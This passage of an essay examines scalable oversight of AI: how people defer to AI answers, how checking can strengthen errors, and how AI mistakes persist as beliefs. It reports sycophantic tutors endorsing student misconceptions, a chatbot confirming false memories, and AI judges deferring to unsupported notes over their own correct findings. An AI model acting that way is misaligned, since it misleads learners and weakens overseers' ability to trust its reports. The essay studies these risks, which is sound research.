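| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored much higher with the model's help than either they or the model scored alone. Participants reported tactics that sounded like good oversight. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, and they reset the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim.

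The participants would have got almost the same MMLU score by answering when they knew and deferring otherwise. If people guess at random among four options when they don't know, a score of 57.2 per cent means they knew about 43 per cent of the answers. If their knowledge was independent of the model's errors, *m* was 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18.4 per cent, and the formula predicts a team score of 75.6 per cent, compared with the 75.4 per cent observed.

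On QuALITY the same calculation predicts 72 per cent, almost 5 points below what people achieved. There they could check the model by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for the words. However, the predictions depend on how good the model's answers were in conversation. With the model's higher score from the table, the calculation gives about 80 per cent for MMLU and 77 for QuALITY. It therefore can't show which strategy people used, only that they could have reached such scores without assessing any of the model's arguments.

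Recchia and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. This would be expected if participants answered at once when they knew the answer and turned to the model when they didn't. It doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations anyway.

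Bowman and colleagues ran the experiment to show that researchers could study scalable oversight, and they acknowledged its limits. Each result came from four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model when working alone. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a truly superior AI could not expect. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99 per cent, only 81 per cent of the answers were right.

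### When people have little knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see how people would do without much knowledge of their own, so they chose two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment (Study 1 in the longer version of their paper), 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could not use the web. Their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022.

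Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent of the time after using the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have beaten the average participant. Neither telling people about a possible £6 bonus nor showing them arguments for both answers made a detectable difference to their overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when it was better than they were.

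Participants also stated how probable they thought each answer was, which shows how well they told the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a person gave to the model's answer. The conversation raised it by 1.51 on average when the model was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For a person who started at 50 per cent, where the log-odds are zero, these shifts give

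1 / (1 + e^−1.51) ≈ 0.82 when the model was right

1 / (1 + e^−0.80) ≈ 0.69 when the model was wrong

In other words, someone who began with no opinion would end up 82 per cent sure of a right answer and 69 per cent sure of a wrong one. Someone who knew that the model was right three times out of four, but could not tell right answers from wrong ones, would be 75 per cent sure of either. Participants had a limited ability to tell the two apart, and the typical conversation made a wrong answer more convincing.

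Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, or 38 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. By this measure, people found about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

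### Twenty minutes of research per question

In Study 2, the main experiment, people had more time and could check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and stated their view again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without any other AI, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew that it was usually but not always right.

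A randomly chosen half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word for "cry". The guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39 participants, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and relaxed the instructions, but with so few people it is hard to say why. The guidance itself may have been part of the problem. Specialists who reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

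More worryingly, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after 20 minutes of research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The bonus did not prevent this. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them a little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got 50 and 58. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12 percentage points for these ten and 4 to 6 for the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Someone who always deferred to GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75 per cent, so seeing its answers may have pulled the scores of both strong and weak participants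 towards that figure. This is only a hint, because the group was small and its members were not assigned at random.

If it is right, an equal average score hides a loss in how many of the AI's errors people catch. Suppose a person working alone is right 73 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. On questions with two possible answers, they will disagree with the AI on 73 per cent of its errors and 27 per cent of its correct answers. Each disagreement therefore needs a closer look, but the disagreements will include most of the AI's errors. People who read the AI's answer first and drift towards it can score the same on average while exposing far fewer of its errors.

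All these results come from old models. Bowman and colleagues used a 2022 model with 52 billion parameters, and Recchia and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. Current models would answer many more of the same questions correctly and contradict themselves less, so the scores are a poor guide to what a person and a current AI can achieve together. The findings about how people weigh an AI's answer are more likely to remain true, although nobody has shown that the effects would be the same size with an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time.

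### How checking can strengthen an error

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who starts out believing that the AI is probably right can therefore be misled even when they check its answer. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it, which could make a reviewer skip the check.

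In their own accounts, many participants treated finding nothing against the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not understand the legal question well enough to decide, and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right.

It can be reasonable to become more confident after finding support. Suppose every AI explanation contains five claims, all true when its answer is right and four true when its answer is wrong. A reviewer who is 75 per cent sure of the answer looks up one claim at random and finds that it is true. This is slightly more likely if the answer is right, so the reviewer should now be about 79 per cent sure. If the claim is false, their confidence should fall to zero.

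When the answer is wrong, four reviewers in five will happen to check a true claim and become 79 per cent confident, while the fifth will find the false claim and drop to zero. Their average confidence falls from 75 to 63 per cent. In general, if people correctly judge how strong their evidence is, checking may mislead some of them, but it should lower average confidence in wrong answers. In Study 2 that average rose, so people must have given supporting evidence too much weight, given missing evidence too little, or found misleading web pages. The last is quite possible, since questions that a model trained largely on web text gets wrong may also be ones on which the web is unhelpful.

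Research on false news has found the same effect without AI. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked thousands of Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some participants to search online first. In the first of five experiments, this raised the chance of rating a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In another, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

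Aslett and colleagues found the effect mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Searching for phrases from a false story can turn up other sites that repeat it. A student who searches for a phrase from an AI's wrong answer might run into the same problem, particularly if the mistake is common, like the false reading of p-values.

Searching can also make people less likely to believe misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet than before, with credibility falling from 2.2 to 1.9 on the study's scale. This may be because good public information about the virus was easier to find than a refutation of a two-day-old news story. Whether searching helps a novice overseer therefore depends partly on what they find, and a textbook that states the correct definition is a better check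 than a page of search results.

### Knowing the AI's view in advance

An AI's opinion can influence reviewers even if they never read its argument. Recchia and colleagues call it "implicit consultancy" when a judge already knows the AI's opinion, or believes they can guess it, before the oversight method begins. Their example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator may already believe the claim because the model is right about so much else, and because their employer would welcome that conclusion.

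This could undermine a method that works well in the laboratory. Experiments on debate usually assign the AI's side at random, so a judge who always sides with a single AI adviser will be right only half the time and soon has reason to be suspicious. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such test, in which a lone adviser did not improve accuracy. In practice, the AI argues for what it takes to be true and is usually right, which gives the judge a good reason to trust it and makes its errors harder to notice. Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers recreate this situation by showing judges the AI's normal answer first, then testing whether the oversight method can overcome the resulting bias.

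The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that people and AI systems did worse together when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. One participant in the 2022 experiment said asking for facts first helped them avoid getting "primed into believing false answers".

An AI brought in to judge another AI's work can also be swayed by false claims. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that could use tools to verify the work of other AI systems. They gave each judge a false note about the result, attributed to an authority but containing no evidence. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that the judge had otherwise got right. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models they tested, the judge checked the work, reached the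 correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### The case for deferring

There is a serious argument for deferring to a more reliable AI. The philosopher Joseph Raz first made it about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the track record argument. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are, and you have no other information. If you sometimes overrule it, you will make mistakes at your own, higher rate in those cases, so you can match its accuracy only by letting its judgement replace yours.

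Zagzebski illustrates this with an experiment in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green, which it does 75 per cent of the time, or red. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about 75 per cent of the trials, as if they could tell which ones would be red. If their choices are unrelated to the sequence, they will be right on only 62.5 per cent of the trials (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Participants in Study 1 did something similar, and performed worse than the model they were consulting.

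The argument applies whether or not the authority is human. Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities of a kind. The argument is especially strong for novices, whose misconceptions can lead them to reject a correct answer.

Lackey replies that always following an authority is not the most accurate policy. People would do better to follow it except when they know it is wrong, which requires them to keep considering their own evidence. This rule of answering when you know and deferring otherwise is more accurate than complete deference by exactly *m*. In the earlier example, where the AI was right 98 per cent of the time, the gain was 0.6 points, and a few misconceptions were enough to cancel it. On accuracy alone, Lackey is right in principle, but the practical difference becomes very small as AI improves. Some defenders of deference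 also allow exceptions. Hexsel argues that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases.

Another of Lackey's objections matters more for learners. People who have relied entirely on an authority have had no reason to gather evidence or to think through what it told them. If they later find that it was unreliable, they have little else on which to base their beliefs.

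*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adds that an AI's mistakes can be harder to notice than a human expert's, because many systems show no hesitation and give no reasoning that a user can follow. Users may also assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know. Lange proposes deferring by default to an AI with a proven record, except when the question lies outside the area where it has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user knows something that the AI probably did not consider.

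These exceptions give people a reason to stay involved even when the AI is better than they are. But novices lack the knowledge needed to notice repeated errors or to recognize that an AI has overlooked something important. Disagreement between sources is the easiest warning sign for beginners to use, because they need only a second source, not an opinion of their own. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems have proven reliable enough to justify deferring to them.

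Deferring to the AI provides no oversight, even where it is the best way to get the right answer. The track record argument assumes that the authority is known to be reliable, which someone has to establish by checking its answers independently. If all the reviewers defer, they will approve everything whether the AI is right or wrong, so their approval is no evidence that its answers are good.

Suppose an update reduces an AI's accuracy from 98 to 90 per cent. Reviewers who always defer will raise no objections before or after the update. Reviewers who independently know 30 per cent of the answers, and object only when they know better, will raise about 6 objections per 1,000 answers before the update and 30 after it. Before the update, their corrections would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but the later jump in objections would alert the developer to a problem.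 Reviewers who had learned the subject entirely from the old version might notice some of the new errors, because those would contradict what they had learned, but they would not notice the old ones.

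## How an AI's error becomes a lasting belief

An overseer who accepts an AI's error but soon forgets it may be no worse at the job next month. The argument's third and fourth premises concern errors that overseers keep as lasting beliefs.

Education researchers have spent decades studying how false beliefs take hold, mostly in learners who weren't using AI, and they still disagree about what a misconception is. Their accounts lead to different predictions about a beginner whose first explanation of a subject is a wrong one from an AI.

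### When the first explanation is wrong

On one long-standing view, learners have coherent theories that happen to be false. George Posner and colleagues argued in 1982 that students, much like scientists, give up a conception only when they are dissatisfied with it and have a replacement that they can understand, find plausible and use on new problems. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer later interviewed children about the shape of the Earth and found that many had merged what they saw with what adults told them. Some described the Earth as a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside it.

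A student who has never learned about p-values has no earlier idea of them to be dissatisfied with, so an AI's false definition only has to be understandable and plausible for the student to accept it. After that, the correct definition has to replace an idea that seems to work. The student may also merge the two definitions, as the children did. For example, after reading in a textbook that a p-value is a probability of data, they may conclude that if the data have a 3 per cent probability under the null hypothesis, that hypothesis has a 3 per cent chance of being true.

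Michelene Chi argues that the most stubborn misconceptions arise when learners put something in the wrong category. Many students think of heat or electric current as a substance, while physicists describe it as a process, and the students then interpret whatever else they learn about it as if it were a substance. If Chi is right, some AI errors should do much more lasting damage than others. An AI that gives the usual threshold for significance as 0.5 instead of 0.05 has made a serious mistake, but a student can correct it by checking a textbook. An AI that presents the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true has put it in the wrong category. The student may then memorize the correct definition and still read the p-value from every drug trial as the chance that the drug does nothing.

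Andrea diSessa doubts that novices have theories at all. In diSessa's account they have many loose intuitions, such as "more effort brings more result" or "closer means stronger", and the wording of a question affects which one comes to mind. People who say that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun may have put that answer together on the spot, perhaps from experience of standing near a fire. A beginner in statistics might similarly feel that a small number means "unlikely". One false explanation from an AI would then link that intuition to one kind of question, so the student might misread a drug trial but define the p-value correctly in an exam. It would probably take many false explanations, in different settings, to produce a consistent error.

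Three questions could help tell these accounts apart. Suppose a student who heard the false definition last week has to define a p-value, interpret p = 0.40, and say whether p = 0.03 means the same for a promising drug as for a far-fetched one. A student with a coherent false theory should get all three wrong in matching ways. One who has put the p-value in the wrong category might recite the definition but get the other two wrong. If the student has only loose intuitions, the answers should change with the wording. Different accounts may be right about different subjects. But if diSessa's account is right about statistics, much of what people pick up from a single AI answer would not yet be a misconception, because their errors would follow no pattern.

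### Repetition and older ideas

Repetition can make people more convinced of a claim even when they learn no new reason to believe it. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues had people read a set of statements and later rate the truth of another set that included some of the same ones. As in earlier research, people rated the repeated statements as truer. The researchers also tested participants' knowledge and found that repetition had this effect even on people who knew the correct answers. Participants who knew that the skirt Scottish men wear is called a kilt still found it slightly more believable that it is called a sari if they had read that claim before. The researchers suggested that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily they process it, without first searching their memory.

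The student in the last section's example made a reasoning mistake by counting the same AI's answer twice as evidence, but repetition can strengthen a belief even without such a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with every statistics assignment may read the false definition a dozen times in a term, and knowing the right one only partly protects them. However, Fazio and colleagues measured small changes in people's ratings of trivia, which falls far short of showing that repetition makes people reason with a false rule.

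People can also keep an older idea after learning the one that should replace it. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as possible. Students were slower and less accurate when intuition conflicts with science, as it does over whether the Earth goes round the Sun, than when the two agree, as they do that the Moon goes round the Earth. This was so even though the students had learned the science years before. A reviewer who has learned the correct definition of a p-value might likewise get it right in an exam but go back to the old, wrong one when skimming a large batch of AI answers.

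However, the intuitions in that experiment went back to childhood. A definition that a student got from a chatbot last month has been used much less and may leave a weaker trace, unless it fits an intuition the student already had. The false reading of p-values probably fits one, because the probability it describes is the one people want.

### Habits, memories, opinions and misconceptions

Experiments on how AI influences people measure several different things. One is a copied habit, a response that a person keeps giving after they stop using the AI. For example, a student who has worked with an AI that misreads p-values might keep marking every result below 0.05 as "the drug works" out of routine, without any particular belief about p-values. Another is a false memory, which the student would have if they remembered a lecturer giving the AI's false definition of a p-value when no lecturer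 did. A third is a shifted opinion, a changed attitude to a question with no agreed answer. The student might, for instance, come to think that journals should rely more on significance tests.

A student has the misconception only if they use the false definition to work out something else, such as what p = 0.40 means. The third premise is about beliefs, so evidence of misconceptions supports it most directly. But even a copied habit could spoil an overseer's later decisions.

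### Errors that continue without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors when they work without it. They invented a disease, Lindsay Syndrome, partly for ethical reasons and partly so that nobody would already know about it. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the sample showed the disease. For about half of them, a sample showed the disease if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest, if it had more light cells than dark. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few who could not apply the rule or who later made too many errors.

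Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, and the researchers said these labels came from an AI. The label was always wrong for samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light, and right for every other type. These samples were harder to judge than most, but people without the AI seldom misjudged them.

In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten that the AI got wrong. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The assisted students therefore overruled the AI on most of the samples it got wrong. The standard deviation in their group was 3.17, larger than the average, so their errors must have come disproportionately from a minority who often followed the AI.

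Experiment 2 added a second phase of 25 samples in which nobody had the AI. In Experiment 3, everyone did 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, but in different orders. Each experiment had just under 200 participants, recruited online. They made the following shares of errors on the samples with 40 per cent dark cells:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
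| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI made roughly half as many errors once it was removed, but still more than three times as many as people who had not used it. The gap between the groups fell from 29 percentage points to 13, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained. In Experiment 3, the errors hardly fell at all. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the share of wrong labels (one in six in Experiment 2, one in four in Experiment 3), and it isn't clear why more of the effect lasted in Experiment 3.

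People who had just classified samples correctly by themselves made as many errors once they started using the AI as people who had used it from the start. Vicente and Matute had expected that working alone first would protect them. The experiment ended after this group had used the AI, so it can't show whether the earlier practice would have helped them recover faster once the AI was gone.

Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not prevent the effect either. In Experiment 2, 58 per cent of the assisted group said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in Experiment 3 about 81 per cent of all participants did. In the first two experiments, but not the third, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate.

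It is less clear what participants had learned. They might have needed time to start looking closely at the samples again after relying on the labels. Vicente and Matute think this can't be the whole explanation, because errors should then have fallen steadily during the unassisted phase of Experiment 3, but they did not. The unassisted phases also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and which participants had never seen with a label. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for those who had not. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

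When errors spread to new cases, participants seem more likely to be following a rule than copying out of habit. Some may have decided that the AI knew something about nearly balanced samples that the instructions had left out. But nobody asked them what rule they were using, so it is safest to say that they copied a habit from the AI, and that the habit may have included a false belief.

In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Fazio, who led the repetition experiment, sees "real novelty" in the finding that the bias continues without the AI. The dermatologist Joseph Kvedar praises the psychological design in the same article but notes that the experiments involved no clinicians and no real diagnostic software. All the phases also took place in a single session, so Vicente and Matute did not test the influence "in the long term" that they write about.

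### How judgements drift

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced an error from people to an AI and back to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. When training answers are inconsistent, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer.

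A new group of 50 people began by working alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed. Their initial answers also shifted, rising to 56.3 per cent "more sad" on average and to 61.4 per cent by the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they could not have been copying its answer to the faces in front of them.

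People who instead saw other humans' answers showed no reliable change, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because of what participants believed about the source. Participants who saw the network's answers presented as another person's reached only 55.3 per cent in the last block.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect in another task, in which people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going from left to right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Working with one that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by more in a follow-up experiment with longer exposure. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. People who can't tell that an AI has affected their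 judgement have little reason to recheck that judgement.

Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers that the image generator Stable Diffusion had made, 85 per cent of which depicted white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager on 32 per cent of trials before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a group that looked at abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the rate went from 28 to 27 per cent.

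In the experiments with faces and dots, participants came to lean one way when judging unclear cases, so this drift is closest to a copied habit. It is weaker evidence of persistence than Vicente and Matute's results because participants kept seeing the AI's answers throughout. Only the experiment with pictures of managers tested people after the exposure had ended, and it did so immediately afterwards. Glickman and Sharot write that further research is needed on how long the effects last.

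### False memories after a week

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested people again a week later. The 200 participants watched a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, one group on a written form, one with a scripted chatbot and one with a chatbot running on a language model. Five of the questions contained false details. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the language model to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so it praised anyone who confirmed the camera and added a few sentences about the footage the camera had probably captured.

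The researchers then counted how many of the five false details each person accepted as memories:

| Questioning after the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the language-model chatbot did not fade over the week. But the control group, who had never faced the misleading questions, made more errors than they had at first, perhaps because they had forgotten more of the video and were guessing. The difference between the two groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, so about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect remained. People who had used the chatbot were also still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

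Participants answered the same test questions both times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers rather than the robbery. Remembering a car that was never there also differs from misunderstanding a subject, because little else that a person believes depends on the car. The chatbot's role is more relevant to learners. The questions introduced the false details, and the chatbot confirmed the mistakes people made in response, much as a chatbot does when it agrees with a student who has misread a p-value.

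### Opinions that shift while people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested sentences either favourable to social media or critical of it. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45 per cent later said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes.

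Few participants noticed the slant. Ten per cent found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own view, and 30 per cent did when the suggestions opposed it. Participants wrote an average of 63 per cent of their sentences without the assistant's help, and most did not simply accept its text.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 people and newer models. In their first experiment, opinions on standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the AI's arguments as a list had a weaker effect than writing alongside the AI.

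In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which makes it more certain that people had changed their minds, but they did not follow participants for weeks afterwards. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". However, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reduced the copying of errors in a diagnosis task by stressing how often the AI was wrong.

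People can reasonably disagree about social media or standardised tests, so none of these opinions was an error. A student usually has firmer grounds for a view about p-values than for an overall judgement of social media, or can at least look up the answer. But one explanation Williams-Ceci considers is that people infer what they think from what they have written. If so, a student who uses an AI's false definition in an assignment could become more attached to it than one who only reads it.

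### Tutors that give way

An AI can also help a false belief last by correcting it and then backing down. Suppose a student tells an AI tutor that p = 0.03 means a 3 per cent chance that the null hypothesis is true, and the tutor corrects them. The student replies that their lecture notes define it that way, and the tutor agrees with the notes. The student may now be surer than before, because the belief appears to have survived a challenge from an expert. On Posner's account, the tutor has also removed the dissatisfaction with the belief that might have led the student to change their mind.

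Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured how often tutors do this. They wrote short dialogues around misconceptions in six subjects, including mathematics, physics and economics. In each, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back by citing notes or a teacher, asking not to be told they are wrong, or using advanced jargon that doesn't apply at their level. They tested two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 4,529 usable replies to the student's objection.

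In 14.1 per cent of those replies, the tutor endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. The two models had almost the same overall rate but tended to fail in different situations. GPT-5.2 failed most often when the student asked to be spared (18.1 per cent) and least often when the student used jargon (7.7 per cent). Claude failed in 17.9 per cent of cases with jargon and 8.9 per cent of cases with pleas. How confidently the student stated the misconception made little difference in most conditions.

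The true rate on these dialogues may be higher. Two AI judges marked the replies, and the researchers settled the judges' disagreements. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in ten. If that proportion held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23 per cent. One of the judges was GPT-5.2, which faulted none of its own replies.

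A tutor sometimes has good reason to soften a correction, because harsh feedback can discourage learners and a course may have its own conventions for notation or framing. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if the tutor confirms or obscures a misconception after the student has pressed for agreement. Their study included no real students, so it doesn't show that such replies made anyone's false belief last longer.

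Longer conversations may make tutoring worse in other ways. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that the rate of teaching failures rose from 17.7 per cent in single exchanges to 77.8 per cent in longer dialogues. The longer dialogues were written to lead the tutor gradually towards a failure, so the higher figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary lessons.

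The closest evidence from real learners comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to find out why two models performed badly. Each student worked on one model with a chatbot that went along with mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Before and after each task, the students judged statements about the problem as true or false and rated their confidence.

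Students' wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth with the correcting chatbot, but did not improve significantly with the agreeing one. The difference was mainly in how confident students were, since the number of correct answers did not differ reliably between the two chatbots. Even so, students achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the model with the correcting chatbot, compared with 5 per cent with the agreeing one. In later interviews, 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. One student told the researchers "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", after spending several exchanges on irrelevant code that the agreeing chatbot had supplied.

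Correction did not always work. One student believed that a model with only six features could not be overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data). The student ignored the correcting chatbot's explanation and later rated the chatbot unreliable. If many learners react this way, companies that train chatbots on user ratings will have a reason to make the chatbots agree with users.

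Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one involved students with misconceptions. But the students already had these misconceptions before they used the chatbots, and the agreeing chatbot left the misconceptions in place. The experiment was also small, lasted a single session, and used chatbots that the researchers had designed to be as different as possible.

### How long the effects last

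The experiments cover much shorter periods than the fourth premise needs:

| Study | What people were left with | Latest test after using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | A copied habit, possibly with a false rule | Same session |
| Glickman and Sharot | A drift in judgement, closest to a copied habit | Same session |
| Chan and colleagues | False memories | One week |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | A shifted opinion | Same session |
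| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in Dolan | A shifted opinion | Short term only |
| Bo and colleagues | Misconceptions they already had | Same session |

None of these studies showed that people who started with no view on a subject were still reasoning from an AI's false explanation weeks later. Research that follows learners for that long is rare. The MIT Media Lab experiment described earlier ran for four weeks, but it measured how well people judged new items, not whether they still believed a particular falsehood.

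Ethics may be part of the reason. Researchers can leave people with a wrong idea about Lindsay Syndrome for a month without harming anyone, but not with a wrong idea about drug trials. They could instead study errors that an AI makes in ordinary use, by recording what it tells students during a course and testing the students on those points at the end of term. They would again need a test of prior beliefs and a comparison group.

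The results of such a study are hard to predict. Most people forget much of what they read once, including false statements, and a student who continues with statistics will probably see the correct definition elsewhere. But participants in these experiments had little reason to think about tissue samples or a robbery after they went home. A student or reviewer who works with p-values every week will keep using the false definition, and may keep asking the AI that supplied it.

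## What a correction changes and what it leaves

Suppose a student learned from an AI that p = 0.03 means a 3 per cent chance that the null hypothesis is true. Even after reading, understanding and accepting a correction, they may still reason as if the old definition were right. This is called the continued influence effect, and much of the research on it uses a story about a warehouse fire.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert ran the best-known version in 1994. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes how American psychology students read a series of short messages about a fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and some messages later that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.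 Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them more often when explaining the fire. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large.

The control group is essential because people can think of a false explanation by themselves. When Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French-speaking adults, they asked six questions and had participants divide ten points among four possible answers to each. The corrected group gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving the paint and gas, while people who had never read about them gave 15.8. The effect was less than half the size of the original. In 2019, Connor Desai and Reimers had found no difference between the groups, but their control group also read the words "oil paint and gas cylinders", in a message denying that the closet had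 contained any. The effect is probably real, but often smaller than the 1994 result suggests.

### Why people keep using a claim they know is false

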